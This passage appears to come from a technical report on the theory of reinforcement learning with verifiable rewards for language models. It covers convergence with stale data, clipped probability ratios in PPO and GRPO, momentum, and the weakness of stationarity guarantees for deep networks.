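When $S=1$, $q$ equals $\pi$ and this is the ordinary policy gradient. With more steps, the policy moves towards $q(y)\,r(y)/J(q)$, which is the old policy with each response's probability multiplied by its reward and then normalised. This target has a higher expected reward than $q$, so the next batch starts from a better policy.

Wang and colleagues prove that training converges to the best response for any fixed $S$, provided that $\eta$ times the highest reward is below 4. They also prove that the shortfall after $T$ gradient steps is exactly of order $1/T$ for any such $S$. Old data only lengthen the initial phase. Ignoring constants, one batch reduces a shortfall of $d$ by the smaller of $\eta Sd^2$ and $d$. When $d$ is large, the policy comes close to its target before the $S$ steps are finished, and the remaining steps add little. Once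 $d$ falls below about $1/(\eta S)$, a step on old data helps about as much as a step on new data. For $\eta=1$ and $S=512$, this threshold is about 0.002.

Old data can even speed up training. Policy gradient can drift towards a second-best response and stay there for a long time, as the section on exact gradients showed. Wang and colleagues prove that if the best of $K$ responses starts with a small probability $x$, on-policy training needs at least on the order of $x^{-(K-1)}$ steps, while a suitable $S$ of about $1/x$ reduces this to $x^{-1}\log(1/x)$. For three responses and $x=0.0005$, the two formulas give 4 million and 15,000 steps, ignoring constants. Old data helps because fitting the target exactly multiplies the odds of the best response by at least the ratio of the best reward to the second-best, however rare the best response is. In a simulation with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0.3,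 on-policy training stalled for a long time at a shortfall of 0.3, while training with $S=512$ made steady progress.

These results assume that every expected reward is positive and that only one response is best. A 0/1 reward violates the first assumption, and usually the second. The target then becomes the old policy conditioned on being correct, so fitting it exactly would solve the prompt in a single stage. Training has no second-best response to get stuck on, so the argument for old data no longer applies. In the two-response model, old data slow training down, because the log-odds rise at the rate $2q(1-p)$ instead of $2p(1-p)$, where $q$ is now the old policy's success probability. Raising the success probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes 279 units of time on a single batch, compared with 54 when every step uses fresh data.

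The 0/1 case is therefore hard because training has to find correct responses and generalise from them, and the analysis leaves out both. It assumes unlimited samples, but at $p=10^{-6}$ a batch of 1,000 responses contains no correct ones 99.9% of the time, which leaves no target to fit. If the batch does contain a few correct responses, a large network could memorise their text without improving on new prompts.

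### Clipped probability ratios

GRPO corrects for stale data with clipped probability ratios. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu study a simple version that forces the ratio into the interval from $1/\zeta$ to $\zeta$. This increases all their convergence bounds by a factor of $\zeta^2$. One factor of $\zeta$ comes from the smaller learning rate that large ratios require, and the other from successes whose ratio is as low as $1/\zeta$. With $\zeta=1.2$, the bounds grow by 44%. With $\zeta=11$, the largest ratio allowed in the first reinforcement stage of DeepSeek-R1, they grow 121-fold.

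The theory's best choice is $\zeta=1$, which gives the unweighted update of the main theorems. Suppose the current model gives a correct response a probability of $10^{-6}$, but a search finds it 39% of the time. The exact ratio of these probabilities is about 0.0000026, so a model trained with that weight would learn almost nothing from the success. Clipping at $\zeta=1.2$ raises the weight to 0.83. The theorem does not prove that clipped weights slow real runs by a factor of $\zeta^2$, because that factor appears only in an upper bound.

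PPO and GRPO clip by removing gradients instead of limiting weights. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so clipping does nothing. If the algorithm clipped whole responses at $\epsilon=0.2$, a correct response could gain only about 20% per batch, apart from overshooting, and would need at least 34 batches to go from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5. But GRPO usually clips token by token. If each token in a 100-token response gains 20%, the response becomes about 80 million times more likely in one batch. A theorem about clipping whole responses therefore has little bearing on the usual implementation.

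Several recent papers analyse PPO's clipping. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) treats the updates on one batch as gradient ascent with an error, and bounds that error. One term in the bound on the squared error grows with the square of the product of the learning rate and the number of updates per batch, so doubling the number of passes over the same data quadruples it. Another term grows as the clipping range narrows. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) also covers the second network that PPO trains to predict reward, but proves only stationarity for the policy. Wang and colleagues cite a stronger result by Dai and others, who prove that PPO with clipping and a KL penalty converges to the global optimum at a linear rate if the sum of the step sizes on each batch is not too large.

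### Momentum

Optimizers such as AdamW update the parameters with a running average of past gradients, known as momentum. At each step, the old average has weight $\lambda$ and the new gradient has weight $1-\lambda$. The conventional value, $\lambda=0.9$, averages over roughly the last ten steps. Earlier experiments had found no consistent benefit from momentum in RLVR. In *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, Wang and colleagues give a possible reason.

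They study natural policy gradient with a KL penalty $\beta$. With exact gradients, the logits move in a straight line towards the optimum. All past gradients then point the same way, and the older ones are longer, so including them lengthens the step. The theorem states that raising $\lambda$ always gives a higher objective after two or more steps, as long as

$$\lambda\le\left(\frac{1-\eta\beta}{1+\eta\beta}\right)^2.$$

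The limit, which equals 0.67 for $\eta\beta=0.1$, keeps the policy from overshooting. The gain from momentum can be tiny. With $\lambda=0.5$, two steps reduce the distance to the optimum to 80.7% of its starting value, compared with 81% without momentum.

Sampling noise can hide a gain of this size. For a fixed $\lambda$ and a fixed amount of training $\eta T$, the expected gain shrinks in proportion to $\eta$, but the random difference between two runs shrinks only in proportion to $\sqrt\eta$. As the learning rate goes to zero, the chance that a run with momentum beats an independent run without it therefore approaches one half. For the gain to stay visible, $\lambda$ has to approach 1 as $\eta$ falls, so that $\eta/(1-\lambda)$ stays constant. If that constant is at most $1/(4\beta)$, the chance that the run with momentum beats the one without it approaches 1.

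In a simulation with ten responses, three of them correct, and $\eta=1/4096$, the average gain with $\lambda=0.9$ was 0.045 times the standard deviation of the difference between runs. With $\lambda=0.999$, which averages over about 1,000 steps, it was 3.8 times the standard deviation.

In GRPO experiments on Qwen3-4B-Base, values of $\lambda$ much larger than 0.9 also improved validation accuracy, both with AdamW and with plain stochastic gradient descent. On Qwen2.5-32B, mean accuracy over three seeds after 150 steps was 44.2% without momentum, 44.3% with $\lambda=0.9$ and 46.1% with $\lambda=1-10^{-9}$. Over 150 steps, the largest value gives effectively the same weight to every gradient since the start of the run. The theory supports a larger $\lambda$, but it does not predict the best value for AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update and does not follow the natural gradient.

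### What theorems guarantee for deep networks

The features of a deep network change during training, and no known inequality relates the size of the gradient to the remaining shortfall throughout training. General convergence theorems for GRPO-like methods therefore rely on smoothness and prove stationarity. According to Huang and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Pang and Jin applies classical gradient-descent theory in this way to GRPO and related algorithms.

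Their own theorem shows how such a proof works. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the parameters move, one step with the learning rate given above improves the expected objective by at least

$$\frac{\|\nabla J\|^4}{2L\,\big(\|\nabla J\|^2+V/N\big)},$$

where $V$ is the variance of a one-response estimate. The total improvement cannot exceed the initial shortfall, so the average of $\|\nabla J\|^4$ over $T$ steps is at most a constant over $T$. The average of $\|\nabla J\|^2$ is then at most of order $1/\sqrt T$.

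The theorem applies to any smooth policy, but its assumptions are strong. One bounds the sum, over all possible responses, of the largest squared score each response can have. For a tabular policy with $K$ responses, this sum is $2K$, which is 20 billion for the ten-token answers of the first section. The theorem also requires a baseline that does not depend on the response it is applied to, and allows no other change to the reward. Huang and colleagues list GRPO and PPO as violating this condition.

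The conclusion is weak even where the assumptions hold, because the gradient can be small whether the policy usually fails or usually succeeds, as the two-response example at the start of the report showed. In their 2023 paper, Mei and colleagues call stationarity "an extremely weak guarantee" for a choice among separate responses. If the constant in the bound were 1, the bound on the average squared gradient would be 0.0098 after 10,400 steps, the number DeepSeek-R1-Zero took. In the two-response model, a policy that succeeds 7% of the time satisfies this bound just as well as one that succeeds 93% of the time.

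At $p=0.0001$, the squared gradient is already $2\times10^{-8}$ before any training. The bound reaches that level only after $2.5\times10^{15}$ steps, and even then it is consistent with a policy that has never moved. The vanishing-gradient theorem that Razin and colleagues proved in 2023 implies that deep language models have the same problem.

The GRPO bound of Ge and colleagues also guarantees only stationarity, and it applies to log-linear policies trained on fresh data. It is better than the bound for the unnormalised gradient when a coefficient measurable during training is below 1. In a run of IS-GRPO on a 7B model, the coefficient fell below 1 early and ended at 0.47, but normalisation did not clearly improve accuracy at that size.
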